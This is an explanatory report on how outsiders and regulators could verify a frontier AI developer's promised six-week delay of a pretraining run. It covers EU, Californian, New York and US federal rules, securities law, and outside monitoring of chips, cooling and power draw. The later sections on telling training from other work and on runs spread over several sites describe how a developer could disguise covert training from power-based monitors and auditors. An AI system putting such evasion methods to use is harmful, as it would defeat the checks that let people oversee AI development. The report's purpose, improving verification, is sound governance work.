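Investors didn't treat the delay as bad news. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the essay, according to Parekh. On the day the essay appeared, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, ABC News reported. Parekh thought the essay differed from earlier ones because it came with actions that had "real costs attached". If the costs were real, investors apparently expected them to be small, or thought customers and regulators would reward Anthropic for its caution. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single day, and shareholders had no better evidence than anyone else of how the company was using its chips.

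Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14-day wait was absurdly short. He supposed that Anthropic was six generations away from losing control of its models, and that no progress at all would happen during each wait. The promise would then buy

6 × 14 = 84 days,

less than three months before a probable catastrophe. He thought that six generations might well be too many. By the same sum, the wait that Amodei proposed for the law would buy between 360 and 540 days. Häggström had earlier compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After the second essay he changed the figure to 85.

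Calling the wait a first step partly answers this criticism, since Anthropic can lengthen it, but Amodei offered no timetable. Häggström's main complaint, which a timetable would not resolve, was that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors would do the same. Häggström argued that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay its destruction, whatever others do.

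RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position by supposing, for illustration, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But people who want Anthropic to stop also hope its example would persuade others. If a halt by everyone had a 95% chance of going well, stopping would be the better choice once the chance of persuading everyone exceeded about 57%, because 0.60 + 0.57 × 0.35 ≈ 0.80. Few people would put it that high today. The defence is weaker for the waiting period, because extending it from 14 days to 60 is a much smaller step than stopping and would lose Anthropic the lead only if that lead was very narrow.

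Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questioned how much Anthropic needs the lead. In his reading, the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run its "Race to the Top" on safety, which pushes its rivals to run both races. He doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also pointed to Amodei's admission that a company can still influence others from second place. If that is right, a six-week delay does less harm to Anthropic's stated aims, and the company could wait longer. Mowshowitz was more favourable about the proposed law, and agreed that states should remain free to regulate frontier AI.

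Politicians and campaigners objected too. Semblen lists Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI, and Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation. Germany's digital minister, by contrast, worried that a slowdown might come at Europe's expense while it was still trying to catch up.

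The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He thought this would probably require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. His group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. A pause can show this only if Chinese officials can tell that it is real, and Anthropic has so far given them no evidence of its own delay beyond Amodei's word.

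## Laws on notifying and reporting training runs

No law prevents Anthropic from immediately starting the training run it promised to delay. Because the promise is voluntary, the company can withdraw it unilaterally, which it could not do with a binding rule. The table compares the delay with two laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

| | Anthropic's delay until January | The EU's duty to notify | California's SB 53 |
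|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | Any company putting a model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for large ones |
| Who can withdraw it | Anthropic | EU lawmakers, though the Commission can adjust the threshold | California's lawmakers, though each developer can rewrite its own safety framework |
| Who checks | No outsider so far | The Commission's AI Office | The state's attorney general, after a suspected breach |
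| What a breach costs | Trust, and possibly a lawsuit | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

Neither law forbids a training run or restricts when one can start, so a developer could obey both and train its next model at any time. Such laws might help verify a promise about future training if they required developers to tell a regulator when a run starts.

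### The EU's notice before a large run

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, even if the company has no office there.

The words about the future can apply to a run that hasn't started. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasoned that developers allocate compute before the large pretraining run, so they should estimate the total before starting. They can use the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. For an invented model with 500 billion weights, all of them active for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of training data,

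C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company would have to notify the Commission, because its estimate is six times the threshold. It would report the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. A company whose estimate fell below the threshold would have to keep tracking its compute in case the total grew. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

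The guidelines don't list the start date among the details a notice should contain, and the notice may arrive after the run has begun. If a company made its estimate on the day it started training and gave notice two weeks later, the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips would already have performed about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the threshold. But the Act requires notice "without delay", so a company that always used the full two weeks would be taking a legal risk.

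Anthropic's delayed model will probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, since the illustrative cluster would pass that in three days. If the company planned to start in November and to sell the model in the EU, the Commission may already have a notice. A notice would support Amodei's account that the run was due to begin before January. But it wouldn't show whether the run has begun since, because Article 52 doesn't require a company to report delaying, pausing or restarting a run.

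A provider doesn't need to send a new notice for later training of the same model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of one lifecycle. If OpenAI had already notified the Commission about the model it meant to use in its "largest planned frontier RL run", it could hold back, start or cancel that run without sending another notice.

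The duty may not apply to a model that never reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company could train a very large model for internal use, then use its outputs to train a smaller one for sale, a process called distillation. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. It does include the compute used to generate private synthetic data with the larger model, which could push the total over the threshold.

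### The Commission's powers and what they cost a developer

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies that were then training or planning a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks. But it could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations for those models.

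*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches, and for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also designate a model as one with systemic risk when the provider hasn't reported it, so hiding a model doesn't free its provider from the law's other duties.

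The Commission can request information, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks. The law firm Sorainen reported that the Commission adopted detailed rules for such proceedings on 20 July 2026, including how it gets access to a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about how they were handling that risk.

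These requests could be more useful than Article 52 for verifying that a company has delayed a run. The Commission may ask for information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the Act. If it could connect the timing of a run to one of the company's duties, such as protecting the model's weights, it could ask whether training had begun and fine the company for a misleading answer. But it would need a reason to ask and a way to check the answer.

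The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Raising it would let the staff concentrate on fewer companies, but it would also let developers use more compute before they have to notify anyone.

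Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to make a company's commitments binding by decision. The company can offer them only during a dialogue with the Commission about whether to require it to reduce a particular systemic risk. A developer that wanted others to believe it would delay a training run could offer the delay as a commitment. It would then face a fine for breaking the commitment and could no longer withdraw it on its own.

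### How much a missing notice proves

Suppose the Commission has received no notice about a developer's next model. How confident can it be that training hasn't started? Let s be the probability, before considering the missing notice, that the developer has secretly started a run above the threshold. Let r be the probability that it would have notified the Commission if it had. If a developer that hasn't started sends no notice, the probability of a secret run falls from s to

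s(1 − r) / (1 − sr).

A missing notice is useful evidence that a developer hasn't started a training run only if a developer that had started would probably have sent one. Suppose the Commission initially puts the probability that a developer has started at 20%. If a developer that had started would have sent a notice with 50% probability, the missing notice reduces the Commission's estimate to about 11%. If that probability is 90%, the estimate falls to about 2%, but if it is only 10%, the estimate stays at about 18%.

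Fines make r higher, and confidentiality may too. A company that misled the public about a run might still tell the Commission, because an honest notice would avoid a fine without revealing the run to customers or rivals. The public would learn little from such a notice. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it has to protect trade secrets, and Article 52 doesn't require the list to include training dates.

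The calculation fails if developers notify the Commission well before they start training. The Commission may then have identical notices from an honest company that is still waiting and a company that is already training. A regulator can learn from a notice that a developer has planned a run, but would have to check the developer's chips separately to confirm that the run hasn't begun.

### The federal reporting rules that lapsed

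The United States briefly had a rule that covered planned training more directly. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training powerful general-purpose models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence.

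Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The reporting threshold was initially a peak of 10^20 operations per second, exactly the peak of the illustrative cluster. A verifier needs this kind of information to find undeclared compute, and the EU's notice about a model doesn't include it.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reporting quarterly. Its draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, would have applied to any American company that was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. After its first report, a company would have had to disclose any further activity for seven more quarters, or affirm that there was none.

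That affirmation would have been close to a signed statement that no large run was under way or planned. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so a company could have been prosecuted for lying in it. The reports could also have helped officials verify a delay. If the rule had been in force in 2026, Anthropic's reports would probably have recorded a run planned for November and later a change to January. Officials would then have had the original plan, written before the company had any reason to exaggerate the delay.

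The proposal never took effect. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and no published federal rule has replaced it. The order was still in force when OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had begun training its next frontier model. If that run was due to exceed 10^26 operations, OpenAI had to notify the government, but neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly whether it did.

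### What California and New York require

California's law covers companies that train frontier models but does not require them to announce their training runs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model meant to exceed 10^26 operations. A company therefore falls under the law when it starts its first such run, not when it only plans one, and it remains covered between runs.

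California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it makes the model available to others. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, usually every three months. The office accepts reports of serious incidents through the same channel. None of these duties requires a developer to report the start of a training run. The law firm ZwillGen noted that SB 53 left out the pre-training safety requirements of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

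California may later make it easier to tell which developers SB 53 covers. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to its definitions by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Better definitions wouldn't require developers to announce a run, but they would make such a requirement easier to apply if lawmakers added one.

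SB 53 can, however, give legal force to a developer's own promises. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to do so. If Anthropic's framework said it would not begin pretraining before a certain date, the attorney general could seek a penalty for starting earlier.

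The company could also rewrite the framework. It would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The illustrative cluster needs only about 29 days to pass California's threshold, so the company could drop its promise, start training and cross the threshold before the public found out. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of a large run, unless a court counted many separate violations.

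Developers can avoid even this by keeping their strongest promises in another document. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pause development at the Critical threshold, but its framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. There, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if its remaining risk is too high. It also says that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for continued development, which suggests that OpenAI might stop work on a riskier model but doesn't commit it to doing so.

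SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. It also forbids all frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A public claim to have delayed training for safety could fall under this broader ban, wherever the company made it. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

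The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). It will require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on models by the time they deploy them, and send the state confidential risk summaries. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. None of the duties the paper describes applies to the start of a training run.

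Anthropic may be days from starting its delayed training run when RAISE takes effect. The law would newly prohibit the company from misleading New York in its risk submissions, but it would still not require the company to tell the state when pretraining began.

### The White House Accord and a proposed ban

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

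The deadlines make the Accord more specific than most promises, but they don't make it binding, and neither deadline concerns when a company trains. The timing also makes Anthropic's delay harder to check. An auditor hired by the end of December could in principle confirm that the run had not yet begun. But if the delay lasts exactly six weeks, Anthropic will start by about 11 January, nearly three weeks before the standards are due. A company would therefore need to keep records that would show the delay and ask its auditor to check it specifically.

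The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is only a bill, but it would do much more than require companies to report training runs. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). Companies that paused under such a law would not risk violating antitrust law. A ban would make verification more important than it is for a voluntary promise, because the government would need to detect anyone who trained in secret.

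### When a promise can count as deception

General laws against deception can apply to a training commitment even if it was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that could affect what they buy or do. It has applied this standard to companies that broke privacy promises, and state attorneys general enforce similar laws.

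In Anthropic's case, the FTC would have to show that the delay mattered to customers. Some might choose Claude because Anthropic appeared more cautious than other developers, but many care only about the product they can use today. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim matters to customers, though Anthropic could reply that an essay about national policy wasn't meant to sell anything. The FTC would also have to show that the company had never postponed the run or never meant to wait, because later changing a sincere plan doesn't make the original statement a lie.

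The FTC may be more useful as an investigator. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can compel companies to provide information without accusing them of anything, as it did in September 2025 with companies offering AI companion chatbots. Pao and colleagues say that inquiry covered what the companies had told users about their products. The FTC could use the same power to compare developers' public statements about training with their records, but it has not announced such an inquiry.

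### Securities law and the January delay

Because Anthropic is now a listed company, investors can also sue if it misleads them. Under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. They must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was extremely reckless, and that they lost money as a result.

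The SEC has already pursued companies over claims about AI. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes settlements in March 2024 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have. The rule can also cover a developer that lies about a training delay, even though the developer would be hiding some of its work rather than exaggerating it.

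A lawsuit involving Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, shows how much wording can matter. Cruise had described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". According to Pao and colleagues, the court ruled that investors would understand "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. But Level 4 has a technical definition that the court could check the claim against. The court allowed parts of the lawsuit to proceed, without finding the company liable.

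In a dispute about Anthropic's delay, "pretraining" could be treated like "Level 4", as a term with a standard definition. The European Commission defines a large pretraining run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. If Anthropic started such a run in December and called it a test, investors could cite that definition against the company. It would be harder for them to challenge months of midtraining on an older model, because midtraining has no standard definition and Amodei never said it would stop.

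A literally true statement can mislead if it leaves out something that changes its meaning. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that investors can sue over such half-truths under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements, but not over silence alone. Anthropic therefore has no general duty under that provision to tell investors how it uses its chips. Whether its account of the delay was a half-truth would depend on what it left out and how investors understood the essay.

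The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company's forward-looking statement from private lawsuits if it comes with meaningful warnings about what could change. Without such warnings, investors who sue must still prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. A plan to begin pretraining in January is forward-looking, but the claim that Anthropic "had delayed" a run gets less protection because it is mostly about something that had already happened.

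This protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares. Lawyers could disagree about whether the essay was connected to the offering. The protection also doesn't apply to cases that the SEC brings. If Anthropic intended to wait but changed its mind in December and said nothing, investors would face another difficulty, because courts disagree about when a company must update a statement that was true at the time.

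Investors would also have to prove that the delay mattered and that they lost money when the truth came out. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but the essay also covered proposed laws and other steps the company was taking. News that a run had started early might please some investors, since the model could reach customers sooner. Others might sell because they no longer trusted the company, or because they expected regulators to punish it.

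The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Courts often dismiss broad statements about safety as puffery, meaning talk too general for anyone to rely on. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because investors are less likely to be able to test it against a formal definition. That is sensible advice for avoiding lawsuits, but a verifier needs exact terms, which also make a promise easier to use against the developer in court.

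Reports to regulators could become important evidence in investor lawsuits. In the Cruise case, the court compared what the company had told the public about an accident with what it had to tell regulators. Investors could make the same comparison with an EU notice or a California risk summary if they obtained it during a lawsuit. But the 1995 Act generally prevents them from demanding a company's internal records until their case has survived a motion to dismiss, and to survive it they must already have specific facts suggesting that the company knowingly misled them. In a dispute about a secret training run, those facts would have to come from an insider or from the run's effects outside the data centre.

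## What outsiders can observe without access

A journalist, rival or foreign government that doubts a developer's claim that it has not started a training run can still find out roughly how many chips the company has, where they are and how much electricity they could use. Learning what the chips are computing is much harder.

### Chip purchases and cloud contracts

Chip sales put a rough upper limit on what a developer could train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

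AI companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. A count of Amazon's chips therefore doesn't show how many Anthropic is using. A published cloud contract identifies the customer, but the customer can usually use the chip-hours for training, experiments or serving its own users. The same problem applies to the Morgan Stanley note about GPT-5.

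It is also hard to infer dates from chip purchases. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold, and an error of six weeks in that assumption would be as long as Anthropic's entire delay.

### Satellite images and cooling

Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Several organisations track construction this way. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that one of the main models, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

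Its researchers first look for sites in news stories, company announcements and earlier databases, then buy satellite images and search for building permits. They recognise an AI data centre by its rows of cooling units with fans, its backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. The cooling units also reveal the site's size, because the chips turn their electricity into heat that the equipment must remove. From the number and diameter of the fans, the researchers estimate how much heat each unit can handle, and then calculate

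IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. The researchers often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI's estimates are fairly accurate. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had only indirect figures for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW means the true value is probably between roughly 70 and 140 MW.

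Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

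Cooling equipment can show, at most, how much computing a site can support. Thermal images from drones can help to establish that the site is operating, but not who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, yet lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". If analysts aren't sure which laboratory uses a data centre, they are even less able to tell which model it is training.

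### Telling training from other work

Electricity use can reveal more than cooling equipment can, because power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle during training. In each step of a typical large run, all the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* describes a larger swing, in which a data centre's demand may fall by 300 MW in moments when a training phase ends and rise just as suddenly when training resumes.

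Grid operators already have sensors that can track slow oscillations well, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026). The operators might therefore notice from outside that a large site was training a model. Journalists and rivals don't have these readings, and a foreign government would have to steal them or negotiate for them.

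Several studies tested how well such signals distinguish training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings such as temperature and memory use from counters built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter on the supply to a whole facility.

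| | Design | Main result | Hardest disguise tested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, with nine readings taken every second | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy | Data from the operator's machines, protected from tampering |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | A probe beside the chip |
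| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power readings from a data centre | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of runs within a day | The checker's own meter on the facility's supply |

All three methods need either access to the site or control of a meter on its power supply. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports that the rhythm of training's power draw is also detectable further up the grid. A checker could then work with the electricity company, without the developer's permission.

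A developer can disguise a training run, but doing so slows training or takes more compute. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, the operator trained only a small set of added weights and hid the brief updates among ordinary inference. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best way to hide the run from the facility meter was to vary the amount of work in each step so that no steady rhythm remained. In a small-scale test, training this way took 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a developer that secretly trained through a six-week delay would make only about three weeks of ordinary progress.

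False alarms are a more practical problem. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% error rate, a facility that never trained anything would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many periods, which reduced the false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days. They used simulated data because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. They also acknowledged that some innocent work, such as testing a model in bulk, can have a rhythm similar to that of training.

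A more basic difficulty is that a promise like Anthropic's covers only pretraining. Even a meter that identified training perfectly would raise false alarms over other training, which the promise allows. Kimpson and colleagues note that where a facility is allowed to do some training, a checker must also establish which run a rhythm belongs to and how large that run is.

The total energy used is little help with size, as the same researchers showed in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They describe a chip's power draw as

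P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ covers everything else, such as fans and idle power. A meter measures only P. The operator can change r, for example by using a less precise number format, so the same reading fits many different amounts of computation.

Suppose honest work could plausibly use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation. A cheating operator could do its declared work at 1.0 and use the other 0.4 for hidden operations that need 0.8 each. If its chips have time to spare, it can then hide one operation for every two it declares and keep its total energy use within the plausible range for the declared work.

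On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the researchers found that power readings could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, but those require the developer's cooperation.

A checker could instead record what permitted work looks like and treat anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one chip running a small model. The system caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

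The method depended on honest recordings, however. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level made one kind of hidden training undetectable. The method would also work poorly if a developer were allowed to do midtraining, which would probably look much like pretraining.

Measuring network traffic could show which chips are working together, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the analysis of such data among the unsolved research problems. The measuring devices would also have to sit inside the data centre. Power signals may also become less useful for distinguishing training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could become harder to tell apart as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model must generate many attempts for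 each update.

### Training spread over several sites

In conventional pretraining, the chips exchange results after every step, so developers prefer to keep them close together. In a newer method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then exchanges updates with the others. According to Parshall, this adds very little to total computation unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections.

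An outsider watching one building may see only part of a training run, because a developer can split the run among several sites. Suppose a developer uses five sites, each with an independent 46% chance of being in Epoch AI's catalogue. An analyst would know about at least one of them 95% of the time, but about all five only 2% of the time. Evidence from one site might be enough to raise suspicion, but an analyst would need evidence from all five to rule out a run.

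The training rhythm should still appear at each site, because each site runs its own training steps. But five sites showing this rhythm could be training one new model or running five unrelated experiments. Each site's share of the work is also small enough to look like a large experiment, and the developer can keep serving customers from the same buildings.

An operator could instead try to hide a run by splitting it across many tiny sites. Parshall calculated that a 10^26 FLOP run over two years would need about 130 hidden sites with 16 chips each. Each site would use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Even if the operator hid the sites behind the meters of larger businesses, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

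To finish the same run in six weeks, the operator would need more than 2,000 such sites, plus technicians and electricians to keep them going. A company that wanted to break a short-term commitment could far more easily use data centres that are already publicly known.

### A six-week delay at full power

If a developer promised to delay pretraining its next model for six weeks and its data centre kept running at full power throughout, the power use would have at least six possible explanations.

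| What the chips may be doing | Does it break the promise? | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | No | Power use and network traffic that rise and fall with the customers' day |
| Writing synthetic data or testing existing models | No | Job records, and heavy inference with little outside traffic |
| RL or midtraining on an existing model | No, unless the promise covers all training | Records of the weights each job started from |
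| Running many small experiments | No, if each stays small | The size and length of each job |
| Working for another company that rents the chips | No | The rental contract, or confirmation from the other company |
| Pretraining the delayed model | Yes | A steady rhythm for weeks, plus staff testimony or records of a large job that began with new weights |

Running chips at full power is only weak evidence that a developer is breaking its commitment, because chips are too expensive for most companies to leave idle in any case. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is cheating, and that an honest company would keep its chips fully busy 95% of the time. Seeing full power use would raise the observer's estimate only to about 10.5%.

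A site's exact power draw might help outsiders slightly in telling training from inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power supply unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. A site that stayed within a few per cent of its limit would look more like a training site, but the training could be RL or midtraining.

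An outsider might get daily power-use data from an electricity company. A sharp six-week drop would make the promise more believable, although the developer could have moved the run elsewhere. Most of the other evidence in the table has to come from the developer's records or staff.

### Staff and leaks

Employees can know the purpose of a computing job, which meters can't measure. A large pretraining run involves people who prepare the data, monitor the model's error, repair failed machines and allocate chips among teams. Insiders like these told reporters about Arrakis, a model OpenAI cancelled in 2023. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

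The number of people who know makes a large difference. If each of n employees would independently report a secret run with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is about 87%. With 20 employees, it is about 18%. Real employees aren't independent, because they share an employer, a culture and often a belief that their company is the responsible one. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

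A company can limit how many employees know about a training run by restricting access to the project or giving the run an uninformative name. Many employees also own shares in the company, which might lose value if they exposed a broken promise. Confidentiality agreements deter others from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the agreements became public.

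Employees who report a broken voluntary promise may not be legally protected. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, either within the company or to the authorities, but breaking a voluntary promise may be neither. An employee who went to a journalist would have less protection than one who went to the attorney general.

To make its commitment more credible, a developer could release its employees from confidentiality on the single question of whether the training run has begun, and publish a definition of "begun" so that employees know what counts. The absence of reports would then be better evidence that the run hasn't begun than it is now, when outsiders can't tell whether employees are silent because nothing has happened or because they are afraid to speak.

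An anonymous source who leaks information may misunderstand a project or have a grudge, and the company can deny the story without opening its records. Governments can also use spies and intercepted communications, which Baker and colleagues note may not require the other side's cooperation. But third parties find such evidence hard to check, and a government that publishes it risks exposing its source. A company deciding whether to slow down may find an official's claim that a competitor is cheating no easier to verify than the competitor's denial.

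### Evidence after release

A released model contains some clues to when its developer trained it. The best known is its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little information about the world. Researchers can estimate this date by asking the model about events from successive months, with web search turned off. The answers usually become less reliable before the true cutoff, because people keep writing about events long after they happen, and the training data includes only the earliest accounts of the most recent ones.

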